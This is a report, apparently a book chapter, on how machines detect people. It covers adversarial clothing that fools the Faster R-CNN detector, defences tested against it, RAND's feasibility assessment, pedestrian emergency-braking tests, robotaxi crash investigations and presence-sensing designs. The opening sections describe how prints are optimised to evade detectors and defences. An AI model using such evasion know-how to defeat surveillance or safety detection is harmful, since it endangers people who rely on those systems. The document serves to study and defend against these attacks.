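### Fitting a pattern to a detector

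To design such clothing, a computer simulates a dressed figure in many scenes and adjusts the print until the detector is, on average, much less confident that a person is there. For a print p and n simulated views, it tries to make this average as small as possible:

S(p) = [s(p, v₁) + s(p, v₂) + … + s(p, vₙ)] / n

Here s(p, v) is the detector's confidence score for the figure in view v.

The scores come from one detector, and a detector with a different design or different training images may score the same print quite differently. The simulated views also cover a limited range of distances, angles and lighting, and even within that range a low average can include a high score. Suppose the detector scores the wearer 0.05 in nine views and 0.75 in a tenth, from the side. The average is only 0.12, but with a threshold of 0.5 the detector would still find the wearer from the side.

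Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, point out that manufacturing, light and distance usually make a pattern less effective on real clothes than in simulation. From far enough away, the camera has too few pixels to record the print.

### One outfit against nine defences

Researchers have proposed many ways to protect detectors from computed patterns, but have mostly tested these defences against a printed square that covers a small part of the body. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspected that such tests were too easy. They first tested FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong activity inside the network. Against a square of the usual size, Faster R-CNN kept an average precision above 53% with FNC, compared with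 37% without it. When they made the square 1.5 times as wide and designed it to overcome FNC, the protected detector did no better than the unprotected one.

Clothing covers far more of the body than a square does. In simulated scenes, the unprotected detector scored 88.5% on figures in a random print and 0.03% on figures in a computer-designed one, so bold colours alone don't explain the effect.

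The researchers then made a shirt and trousers with a print designed by computer to defeat three versions of Faster R-CNN at once. One was unprotected, one had FNC, and one had adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to mislead it. The researchers did not use the other seven defences when designing the print. In on-screen tests, the detector's average precision was at most 17.2%, whichever defence it had.

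For the physical test, two actors wore the clothes and turned in a circle four metres from a camera. The researchers took evenly spaced images from the videos and counted the wearer as hidden in an image if no "person" box both scored above 0.5 and overlapped the true box by more than half. They call the share of images in which the wearer was hidden the attack success rate, which is a miss rate at a threshold of 0.5. The table also gives results for an outfit computed against the unprotected detector alone.

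| Defence | How it works | Missed: outfit for the unprotected detector | Missed: outfit for three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on misleading images | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Filters out suspiciously busy regions | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | Adds a protective border to the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | Softens abrupt changes between pixels | 28.1% | 82.8% |
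| Jedi | Finds busy regions and paints over them | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | Limits unusual activity in suspect regions | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | Outlines patches and removes them | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | Limits strong activity throughout | 95.3% | 98.4% |

Knowing the defence made a large difference in one case. The outfit designed for the unprotected detector hid the actors from the adversarially trained version in only 5.5% of images, but the miss rate rose to 64.8% when the researchers included that version in the design. Yet the same outfit also produced miss rates of at least 69.5% with the seven defences they had not included.

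SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same miss rates as no defence, so they apparently did not treat the clothes as patches. In on-screen tests, SAC also reduced the detector's score on figures in random prints from 88.5% to 48.5%, so a site that used it might miss harmless visitors in loud clothes.

The outfit was generally least effective from the side, where the camera records less of the print. From the front, the miss rate exceeded 80% with every defence. The front view matters most for a guard robot, because someone walking towards it mostly faces the camera.

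Averaged over all angles, most of the defences missed the actors less often as distance grew, though every miss rate stayed above 20% at all the distances tested. The adversarially trained detector missed them more often as distance grew, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute to its difficulty with small objects in general. Some of those misses may therefore have had nothing to do with the print, but the physical results include no run in ordinary clothes to show how many.

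At four metres there can't be many, given the 5.5% miss rate with the other outfit. But the test was small. Every percentage in the physical results is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 images of only two people. The detector is also a 2015 design. The researchers attacked a second detector, FCOS, on screen and got similar results, but did not test it with real clothes.

### Two defences that cover clothing

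Two other papers propose defences meant to work against both clothing and small patches. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-wrote both papers and the study of nine defences, so independent groups have yet to confirm these results. Both papers do digitally test the hardest case, in which an attacker with full access to the model and its defence computes a new pattern to defeat them.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends adversarial training for detectors, which had mostly used faint changes spread over the whole image. It adds small, much stronger patches on the objects and keeps the parts of each patch to which the model is most sensitive. Neither kind of change is enough alone. A detector trained only on patches scored 1.6% and 0.8% against two kinds of adversarial clothing, while the full method scored 60.2% and 56.4%. Training on much larger patches made the detector less robust.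 The researchers suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the model to learn from what remains.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues instead placed a filter in front of a detector that had already gone through ordinary adversarial training. The filter separates the image into layers of detail, from fine to coarse, and blurs any region where one layer is unusually strong, as tends to happen with computed patterns. A low-contrast pattern can get past the filter, but adversarial training prepares the detector for such faint changes. When the detector lacked this training, the filter scored only 15.9% and 4.7% against the two kinds of clothing.

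The table shows the average precision of Faster R-CNN against an attacker who knows the defence. The figures in the first two rows come from Zhang, Chang and colleagues; *PBCAT* reports almost the same ones.

| Protection | Ordinary photographs | Small patch | Clothing with a repeating print | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 96.0% | 55.5% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
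| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| Spectral filter with adversarial training | 96.1% | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

Both defences are a large improvement, but a detector that scores 55% on people in camouflage-style clothing is still unreliable for security. The results also vary between detectors. With PBCAT, a newer detector, DN-DETR, scored 56.8% against the camouflage-style clothing but only 16.8% against the repeating print.

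The spectral defence lowers Faster R-CNN's accuracy on ordinary photographs of people by less than one percentage point. On COCO, which contains many other kinds of object, a stricter version of the score fell from 0.374 to 0.349 with the defence. Other detectors may lose more accuracy. After adversarial training, YOLOv8 scored only 66.3% on the ordinary photographs of people, and the filter lowered that by about another 1.5 points. Zhang, Chang and colleagues had already replaced part of YOLOv8's network because the original lost too much accuracy in this training.

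The filter also increased the time needed to process an image on a desktop graphics card from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds, which reduces the maximum rate from about 44 images a second to 18. PBCAT adds no computation once the detector is in use, but training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for ordinary adversarial training.

The physical tests are much weaker than the on-screen tests. Both papers used existing videos of clothes made before the new defences, so the clothes could not have been designed to beat them. The spectral defence scored 100% on 192 images of each kind of clothing, but adversarial training alone had already scored 99% and 100%, so the filter could barely improve the results. Li, Zhu and colleagues report that their detector found the wearers in most images from four videos, but give no count.

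They argue that success on screen is sufficient evidence, because patterns lose strength in the physical world. The study of nine defences gives a reason for caution, since Jedi ranked first on screen against the outfit for three versions but only fifth when the actors wore it. A convincing test of either new defence would need real clothing designed to defeat that defence.

### RAND's case that such attacks are impractical

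In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US policy research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) argue that attacks designed to hide objects endanger military systems less than the academic literature implies. In their view, attackers need knowledge that is hard to get, printed patterns often fail in the field, and simpler concealment is often cheaper and more effective.

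The researchers measured how much knowledge of the target model helps an attacker by attacking a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time. In a white-box attack, the attacker has an exact copy of the target model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model and must train a substitute, hoping that whatever fools the substitute also fools the target. The researchers also tested three cases in between.

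| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model (white box) | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black box) | 18% |

The attacker did only ten points worse without any inside knowledge, which counts against the argument that attacks require it. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues suggest that the images were so uniform that the substitute closely resembled the target. Blurring the substitute's training images, to imitate an attacker with a different camera, raised the classifier's accuracy only from 18% to 20%.

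These figures don't measure how well someone could approach a robot unnoticed. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and each showed one object from ten categories, none of them people. Random guessing would have scored 10%. The attacker could change every pixel directly, whereas an intruder can change only their own appearance. The classifier's task was also easier than a person detector's, because it didn't have to find anything in a larger scene.

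RAND's field test is closer to a real approach. The team drove a Jeep fitted with printed patches through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three detectors. On screen, the patches had reduced detection almost to zero. In the field, they worked only below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. In the examples from 100 feet, the detectors still marked parts of the Jeep as two separate objects, which would count as an error in a benchmark but could still alert an operator. RAND estimates that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances of real surveillance aircraft.

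A pattern that worked in 99% of images would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 images a second, which RAND considers enough for good software to track a vehicle. That estimate assumes that misses are independent, which is unlikely when someone wears the same print throughout. Even if misses were independent, a person detected in 1% of images would have only about a 0.4% chance per minute of triggering the earlier alarm rule, which requires detections in three of five images, if the images are divided into separate groups of five.

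The claim that plainer methods often work better rests partly on an experiment with sound. Software that identified speakers was right 82% of the time on normal recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% under a computed attack, 56% with added static, and 32% at a lower sampling rate. The comparison favours the simple methods somewhat, because the computed attack was designed against software that transcribes speech. RAND did not run a similar comparison for cameras, where the claim rests on an argument about cost and is supported by the example of the Marines' cardboard box.

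The full-body clothing weakens RAND's premise that a moving target can't carry an effective pattern. The actors were hard to detect through most of a full turn, and from the front at a range of distances. RAND was mainly considering vehicles seen from aircraft, whereas a person approaching a guard robot comes close enough for the camera to record the print clearly. In physical tests, the outfit also worked against seven defences that were not used to design it, which shows that an attacker need not know every detail of the defence.

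But all nine defences protected the same detector, and the researchers had full access to it. The physical test doesn't show that the clothes would work on a robot with an unknown detector, so RAND's point about knowledge of the target still applies. Its arguments about long distances and cheaper concealment also still apply, and RAND also observed that a print made to fool a camera would not fool radar, which remains true.

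RAND advises developers to keep their models and training data secret, and to retrain quickly once they discover an attack. Secrecy is harder for a company that builds its product on a publicly available detector. Attacks are also hard to discover, as Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge, because they are designed to go unnoticed.

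## Road tests and crash records of cars that detect pedestrians

Cars are the most widely tested machines that have to detect people. Self-driving taxis do it all the time, and many ordinary cars do it for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision. Unlike the Marines, the people whom cars miss are not trying to hide, and some wear clothes meant to make them easier to see. Road evidence therefore can't show how often an adversary would get past a detector, but it does show the conditions in which detectors in finished products fail. Official investigators have also published the kind of internal data that nobody has released for the Marines' robot.

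### Reflective clothing

In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a test of how clothing affects pedestrian AEB at night. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road. All three cars used at least one forward-facing camera, and two also had radar.

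The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a retroreflective running jacket, or black clothes with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it shines brightly in a car's headlights. The street lighting was either off or set to 10 or 20 lux. US guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks.

Kidd and Spivey used low-beam headlights and tested every combination of outfit and lighting, with the mannequin crossing from either side. They did up to three runs in each condition, stopping early when the result was clear. Over 167 runs, the CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2% (one collision).

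The table gives the average speed reduction for the two cars that did badly, as reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A 100% reduction would mean that the car stopped in time in every run. At 62%, it was still moving at about 15 km/h on average when it hit the mannequin.

| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
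|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

On an unlit road, the CX-5 slowed by 30% when the mannequin wore plain black, but it did not slow at all when the same clothes had reflective strips. The mannequin's size, posture, path and speed were the same, so only the strips can explain the change. This is much better evidence of a blind spot than the Marines' game, which had no control runs.

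The number of runs also supports this result. If Kidd and Spivey made two runs in each of the six conditions with strips, each of the two cars failed to respond 12 times in a row, which implies a true response rate of at most about 22%, at 95% confidence. Some of the other differences in the table may be due to chance, because each average comes from a handful of runs and Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests. For example, the CR-V slowed more for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20.

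Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers, who can recognise a walking person from a few moving points at the wrists, knees and ankles. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have treated the strips as separate pieces rather than as one human outline. They offer this tentatively, because they could test only how the cars behaved, not what the software detected. Glare is another possible explanation, since bright strips might make a camera shorten its exposure and leave the rest of the body too dark. Glare is less convincing for the CX-5, which did respond to the jacket even though the jacket has a larger reflective area than the strips. Either explanation could account for the CR-V, which did not respond to the jacket or the strips.

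The Forester stopped in time for the strips in every run except one, at 10 lux, when it slowed by 82%. This shows that current technology can avoid the other two cars' failure. The Forester probably didn't rely on radar, since the 2019 model had only cameras. If the 2023 model did too, only the two cars that failed had radar.

### Designing for a standard mannequin

Organisations that test pedestrian AEB use mannequins that meet detailed specifications, so that cameras, radar and other sensors detect them as people. This makes results comparable between cars. Kidd and Spivey warn that it may also encourage manufacturers to design software that works on the mannequin but performs poorly across the variety of real pedestrians.

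In its standard test, IIHS dresses both the adult and the child mannequin in a black shirt and blue trousers. In its earlier night-time ratings, the Forester earned the top grade, "superior", and the CR-V the middle one, "advanced". Buyers could not tell from that grade that the CR-V would fail to respond to a pedestrian in reflective strips. A test with one outfit gives manufacturers little reason to improve detection of people dressed differently, though the study doesn't show that Honda tuned its software to the standard mannequin. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testers vary the clothing.

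The tests covered only three small SUVs from one model year and an adult mannequin crossing at right angles at a single test speed. The strips were on black clothes, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow, which might preserve the human outline.

A test by AAA, the US motoring organisation, suggests that the problem extends to the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance of the pedestrian to a complete loss of detection. The result supports IIHS's finding that the effect of the same clothing depends heavily on the car.

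AAA also found that the cars avoided the pedestrian in 60% of night-time tests in 2025, compared with none in 2019. But Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that AAA advises drivers not to rely solely on these systems.

### Whether cars with pedestrian AEB hit fewer people

In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of IIHS studied whether pedestrian AEB prevents real crashes, which track tests with mannequins can't show. She examined nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years, and compared crash rates for identical models with and without the system. She accounted for headlight quality and drivers' age and gender.

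Cars with automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer crashes that caused injuries. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) gives the results for the nearly 650 crashes whose records included the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning.

| Conditions | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
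|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% |
| Night, without artificial light | None |
| Speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | None |
| Car turning | None |

Pedestrian detection showed no benefit on unlit roads at night. About 34% of US pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019 happened in those conditions, according to federal figures in Streetsblog USA's *STUDY* (2022). A 27% reduction in crashes therefore does not imply an equal reduction in deaths.

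The finding of no benefit on unlit roads is also uncertain, because only some of the 650 crashes happened there, and a small benefit could go unnoticed in so few crashes. Unlit roads often have high speed limits too, so the results for darkness and for speed may partly come from the same crashes.

Track tests can separate the effect of darkness from that of speed, because the testers control the speed. IIHS put eight small SUVs through its daytime pedestrian test in full darkness. The seven with cameras generally did worse than in daylight, typically falling from "superior" to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. The eighth, a Volkswagen Taos with only radar, scored about the same in darkness as in daylight, where it did worst of the eight. Darkness therefore impairs camera-based systems even when the speed stays the same.

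Brighter headlights can restore some of the lost performance. In Kidd and Spivey's test, switching from low to high beams on an unlit road raised the CR-V's speed reduction for the mannequin in black from 0% to 40%, and the CX-5's from 30% to 68%.

Estimates from other crash studies vary. IIHS (2022) cites an analysis that found 35% fewer pedestrian-related insurance claims for cars with the system. Studies of General Motors and Toyota cars found reductions of 14% and 16% in single-vehicle pedestrian crashes, but neither result was statistically significant. Pedestrian AEB was optional on the cars in Cicchino's study, so the owners who bought it may have driven more carefully than others in ways that adjusting for age and gender can't capture.

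None of these percentages measures recall, the share of pedestrians that the software detects. A car would still hit someone who stepped out a metre in front of it even if its detector were perfect, and an alert driver might brake first in a car with a poor one. Police records don't show whether the software detected the pedestrian, so they can't be used to separate failures caused by a blind spot from those caused by a lack of time.

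The cars in Cicchino's study are also getting old. David Aylor, who manages IIHS's tests of driver-assistance systems, said in 2022 that the systems that did best in the dark were too new to appear in the crash data. Given AAA's later results, a study of current cars might find a benefit at night.

### US rules for pedestrian braking

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued a rule requiring new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians from September 2029. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that these vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at speeds of up to 45 mph (72 km/h). NHTSA estimated that the whole rule, which also covers braking for other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000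 injuries.

The carmakers' main trade association asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, said it would endlessly frustrate drivers, and went to court in January 2025. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Small manufacturers would have until 2032. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* notes that the extension comes in a notice of proposed rulemaking, which NHTSA can still change, although some trade reports describe the extension as final.

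NHTSA based its proposal partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Cicchino found no benefit from pedestrian detection in similar conditions among cars five to eight years older. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". This is evidence against claims that manufacturers have solved pedestrian detection at night, though the regulator was also arguing for more time.

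NHTSA has also postponed a softer incentive, according to Jalopnik's *Feds Back Off On Pretending To Care About Pedestrian Safety*. It had planned to require pedestrian AEB for its five-star safety rating from the 2026 model year, but in September 2025 it delayed the change until 2027.

Unnecessary braking is also a problem. Truck drivers told US regulators that shadows from bridges had triggered their emergency brakes. In May 2023 NHTSA began investigating 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle ahead, and some of the trucks had stopped completely in a traffic lane.

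### When the cameras can't see

Investigators with access to a car's data can often find out what went wrong inside the car, which crash statistics can't show. To avoid hitting someone, a car has to sense the person, classify and track what it has sensed, and react in time. Investigators have found failures at each of these steps.

NHTSA is investigating sensing in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the human driver to be ready to take over. The inquiry began in October 2024, after a Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers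 about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents.

Sun glare, fog or dust can leave a camera with too little information for any software to find a person. Tesla has a function meant to detect this and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before the collision. Tesla updated the function after the pedestrian's death, but the new version would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

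The cars' cameras had stopped working properly, and the cars did not register it. A guard robot with the same fault would report an empty yard in thick fog. But the inquiry provides little evidence of how often FSD misses pedestrians. NHTSA found that the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and nine incidents among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a miss rate. NHTSA also suspects that limitations in Tesla's data led the company to underreport crashes.

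The inquiry is still open. In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one about an internal document on the value of radar, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the car news site Electrek.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had classified her. The car's lidar, radar and cameras were all working, and the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

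| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
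| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, but the repeated label changes did more harm than the wrong labels themselves. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. If a tracker records someone at one point and then, a second later, 1.4 metres closer to the car's lane, it can calculate that the person is walking into the lane. If it discards the first position, it can't detect that the person is moving.

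The software filled this gap by treating an object labelled "other" as stationary and predicting that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Both assumptions were wrong for a woman walking across the road. Even the right label might not have been enough to predict her path, because the system assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only if it kept detecting them as pedestrians for long enough to measure their movement.

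The car had plenty of room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away, travelling at 44.8 mph (72 km/h). The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. The car would have stopped in about 42 metres, covering about 26 metres while the braking built up and 16 metres at full strength.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. During the delay, either the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator had been looking down and her phone was streaming a television show. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision. Its design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so it began to slow gradually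 and hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

A guard robot usually has time for a confirmation rule of this kind, but a car at 43 mph travels 19 metres in a second. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a collision.

### A pedestrian the software lost

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

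The taxi had begun tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. It lost continuous track of her two seconds before impact, shortly after the other car struck her, and then identified her only intermittently. She entered the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. Immediate braking would have prevented the collision, according to the technical report that Koopman cites, but the taxi sped up slightly.

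The taxi sent the command to brake half a second later, because its software had registered "occupied space" ahead. This presence detection worked without a correct label, but it came too late to slow the taxi by more than about 0.5 mph before the impact. Cruise wrote in its summary of the findings that the taxi had "unavoidably" struck her, which is hard to reconcile with the technical report's conclusion about immediate braking.

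Cruise's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so the taxi began moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. The lidar could not cover much of the area close to the car and underneath it, but a wide-angle camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so a better sensor alone would not have protected her. The taxi stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against her legs.

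Koopman argues that the software should not have "forgotten" a person whom another car had just hit a few feet away. Motro and Ghosh's tracking method is one way to keep a lost object in memory. The car could also have waited for a remote operator before moving again.

Cruise, which has since ceased operations, recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It wrote in its recall notice, quoted by NHTSA (2025), that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". NHTSA also examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians. Five of the conflicts ended in a collision, and in all five the car had taken some avoiding action. Such failures therefore seem to have been rare, although Cruise selected the reports.

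### Too little time to stop

A car can hit someone even when its detector works properly. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Early accounts, including NHTSA's (2026) when it opened an investigation, said she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a slightly different account based on video evidence, in which she got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and crossed between it and the large SUV ahead.

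The taxi detected the girl once she came into view, according to Popular Science. Waymo said that the taxi braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her, and that its model predicted a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). She had minor injuries. If Waymo's own model is right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver.

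Until the girl stepped out, the SUV hid her from the taxi's sensors, so this was not a blind spot in the detector. The taxi could still have allowed for hidden children by driving more slowly. The distance, d, that a car covers while braking from speed v₀ to speed v₁ at a constant deceleration, a, is

d = (v₀² − v₁²) / 2a

The distance a car covers while braking at a constant rate is proportional to the square of its starting speed minus the square of its final speed. By Waymo's figures, the taxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the pedestrian, which gives 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping from 15 mph gives 15² = 225. A taxi that began braking at the same point from 15 mph, and slowed at the same rate, would therefore have stopped in about 11% less distance than the taxi covered before hitting her, whatever that rate was.

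The taxi was well under the 25 mph limit at the point of impact, which was about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph school zone. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi was still driving too fast for a street full of children at drop-off time.

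## Designs that do not depend on recognising a person

Cruise's taxi braked for "occupied space" although its software had lost track of the woman in front of it. Detecting occupied space avoids most of the blind spots described so far, because someone who rolls, kneels or wears a dinosaur suit still takes up space. Factory vehicles rely on this method, and a guard robot can use it too, but the robot then has to handle everything else that moves around a yard.

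### Stopping for whatever is in the way

A driverless factory vehicle typically carries a laser scanner close to the floor. The scanner sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane many times a second and measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. Software compares those distances with the boundary of a protective zone, and the vehicle stops if anything is inside the zone.

The zone must be long enough for the vehicle to stop in. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

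d = vt + v² / 2a

A vehicle that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.4 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 1.35 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 4.2 metres, so faster vehicles need much longer zones.

The international safety standard for these vehicles, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), also applies to autonomous mobile robots. It requires vehicles to detect people in their path and includes tests for this. The 2023 edition is current, but ISO plans to replace it and has a new draft.

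The US standard, B56.5, specifies simple test pieces instead of mannequins: a horizontal cylinder, a vertical cylinder and a flat plate. The horizontal cylinder is 200 millimetres in diameter and 600 millimetres long, and lies in the vehicle's path. It simulates a human body, according to ASTM (2022), a standards organisation. The vertical cylinder is 70 millimetres in diameter and 400 millimetres tall, roughly the size of a lower leg. ASTM describes both cylinders as flat black, so they reflect little light and are hard for a laser to detect.

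A small, dark cylinder is close to a worst case for a laser scanner. A vehicle that reliably stops for one should also stop for larger and brighter objects in the same place, so a few test pieces can represent a wide range of people, postures and clothes. No equivalent test piece is known for person detectors. When IIHS testers added bright strips to a mannequin, two cars had more trouble detecting it, which nobody could have predicted from the mannequin's size.

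The test pieces have limits too. A beam 15 centimetres above the floor hits the horizontal cylinder, but a beam at 25 centimetres passes over it. A scanner near the floor detects only the legs of a table, so the vehicle could drive into the tabletop. ASTM has compiled a standard set of test objects with characteristics that have interrupted driverless vehicles. It includes a table, a ladder, a chair, forklift tines and a hospital drip stand, as well as the three B56.5 test pieces.

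ASTM (2017) also publishes a test that measures how much of its kinetic energy a vehicle loses when an object suddenly appears in front of it. A vehicle that hits the object at half its original speed has lost three-quarters of its energy, so braking counts in the test even when it comes too late to prevent a collision.

The committee responsible for B56.5 has considered adding a human-shaped test piece, according to Bostelman, Hong and Eastman. This would add little to the testing of a vehicle that only senses whether space is occupied. It would matter more if manufacturers began to use software that recognises people, but they could then design the software to suit the test piece, as Kidd and Spivey fear carmakers do with mannequins.

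### From a safety stop to an alarm

A protective zone a few metres long is too short for a guard robot, which needs to detect people tens of metres away. At that distance, its sensors also register fences, bushes and parked vehicles. The robot can't raise an alarm for every object in range, so it has to detect changes.

A stationary robot can use lidar to detect that something has entered a yard without recognising what it is. It first scans the empty yard, divides the space into small cells and records which are free. If a free cell becomes occupied and stays occupied for several scans, something has arrived. A cardboard box moving across the yard fills cells ahead of it and frees cells behind it, so the robot can detect the box without recognising that a Marine is inside. This is harder for a patrolling robot, which must also know exactly where it is. If its position estimate is off by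 20 centimetres, the walls will seem to have moved.

This method becomes less reliable with distance because the lidar's layers spread apart. With the 16-layer orchard lidar described earlier, about three layers hit a box one metre tall at 10 metres. At 30 metres the layers are more than a metre apart, so the box can fit between two of them. The remedy is a lidar with more closely spaced layers, because better software can't detect an object that no beam has hit.

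The bigger problem is false alarms. Suppose foxes, plastic bags and swaying branches trigger the robot 30 times a night, and one intruder comes each year. The robot would raise about 11,000 false alarms for each real one. A filter that removed 99% of them would still leave about two a week.

A filter that ignores anything shorter than 80 centimetres would exclude foxes, but also an intruder who crawls. Filters based on speed or shape carry similar risks, so each one needs its own test with people in unusual postures. Otherwise the filter may bring back the blind spot that presence detection was meant to remove.

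Whether a site can handle the remaining alarms depends on how long each one takes to check. A guard who spends 15 minutes walking out to each of 30 alarms needs seven and a half hours, almost a whole shift, while an operator who spends 20 seconds on a video clip of each needs ten minutes. Presence detection is therefore much more practical when an operator can check alarms on video. An operator would probably be suspicious of a box shuffling across a traffic circle, but might hardly be looking after thousands of clips of foxes. The workload also grows with the number of robots, and 20 of them would take an operator more than three hours a night.

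Autonomous farm machines also work outdoors among animals and vegetation. BSI's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* sets out principles for designing systems that protect obstacles from these machines. It also covers what manufacturers should tell users about the remaining risks. Makers of guard robots could likewise tell users which postures, coverings and distances make their detectors unreliable.

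### Combining sensors

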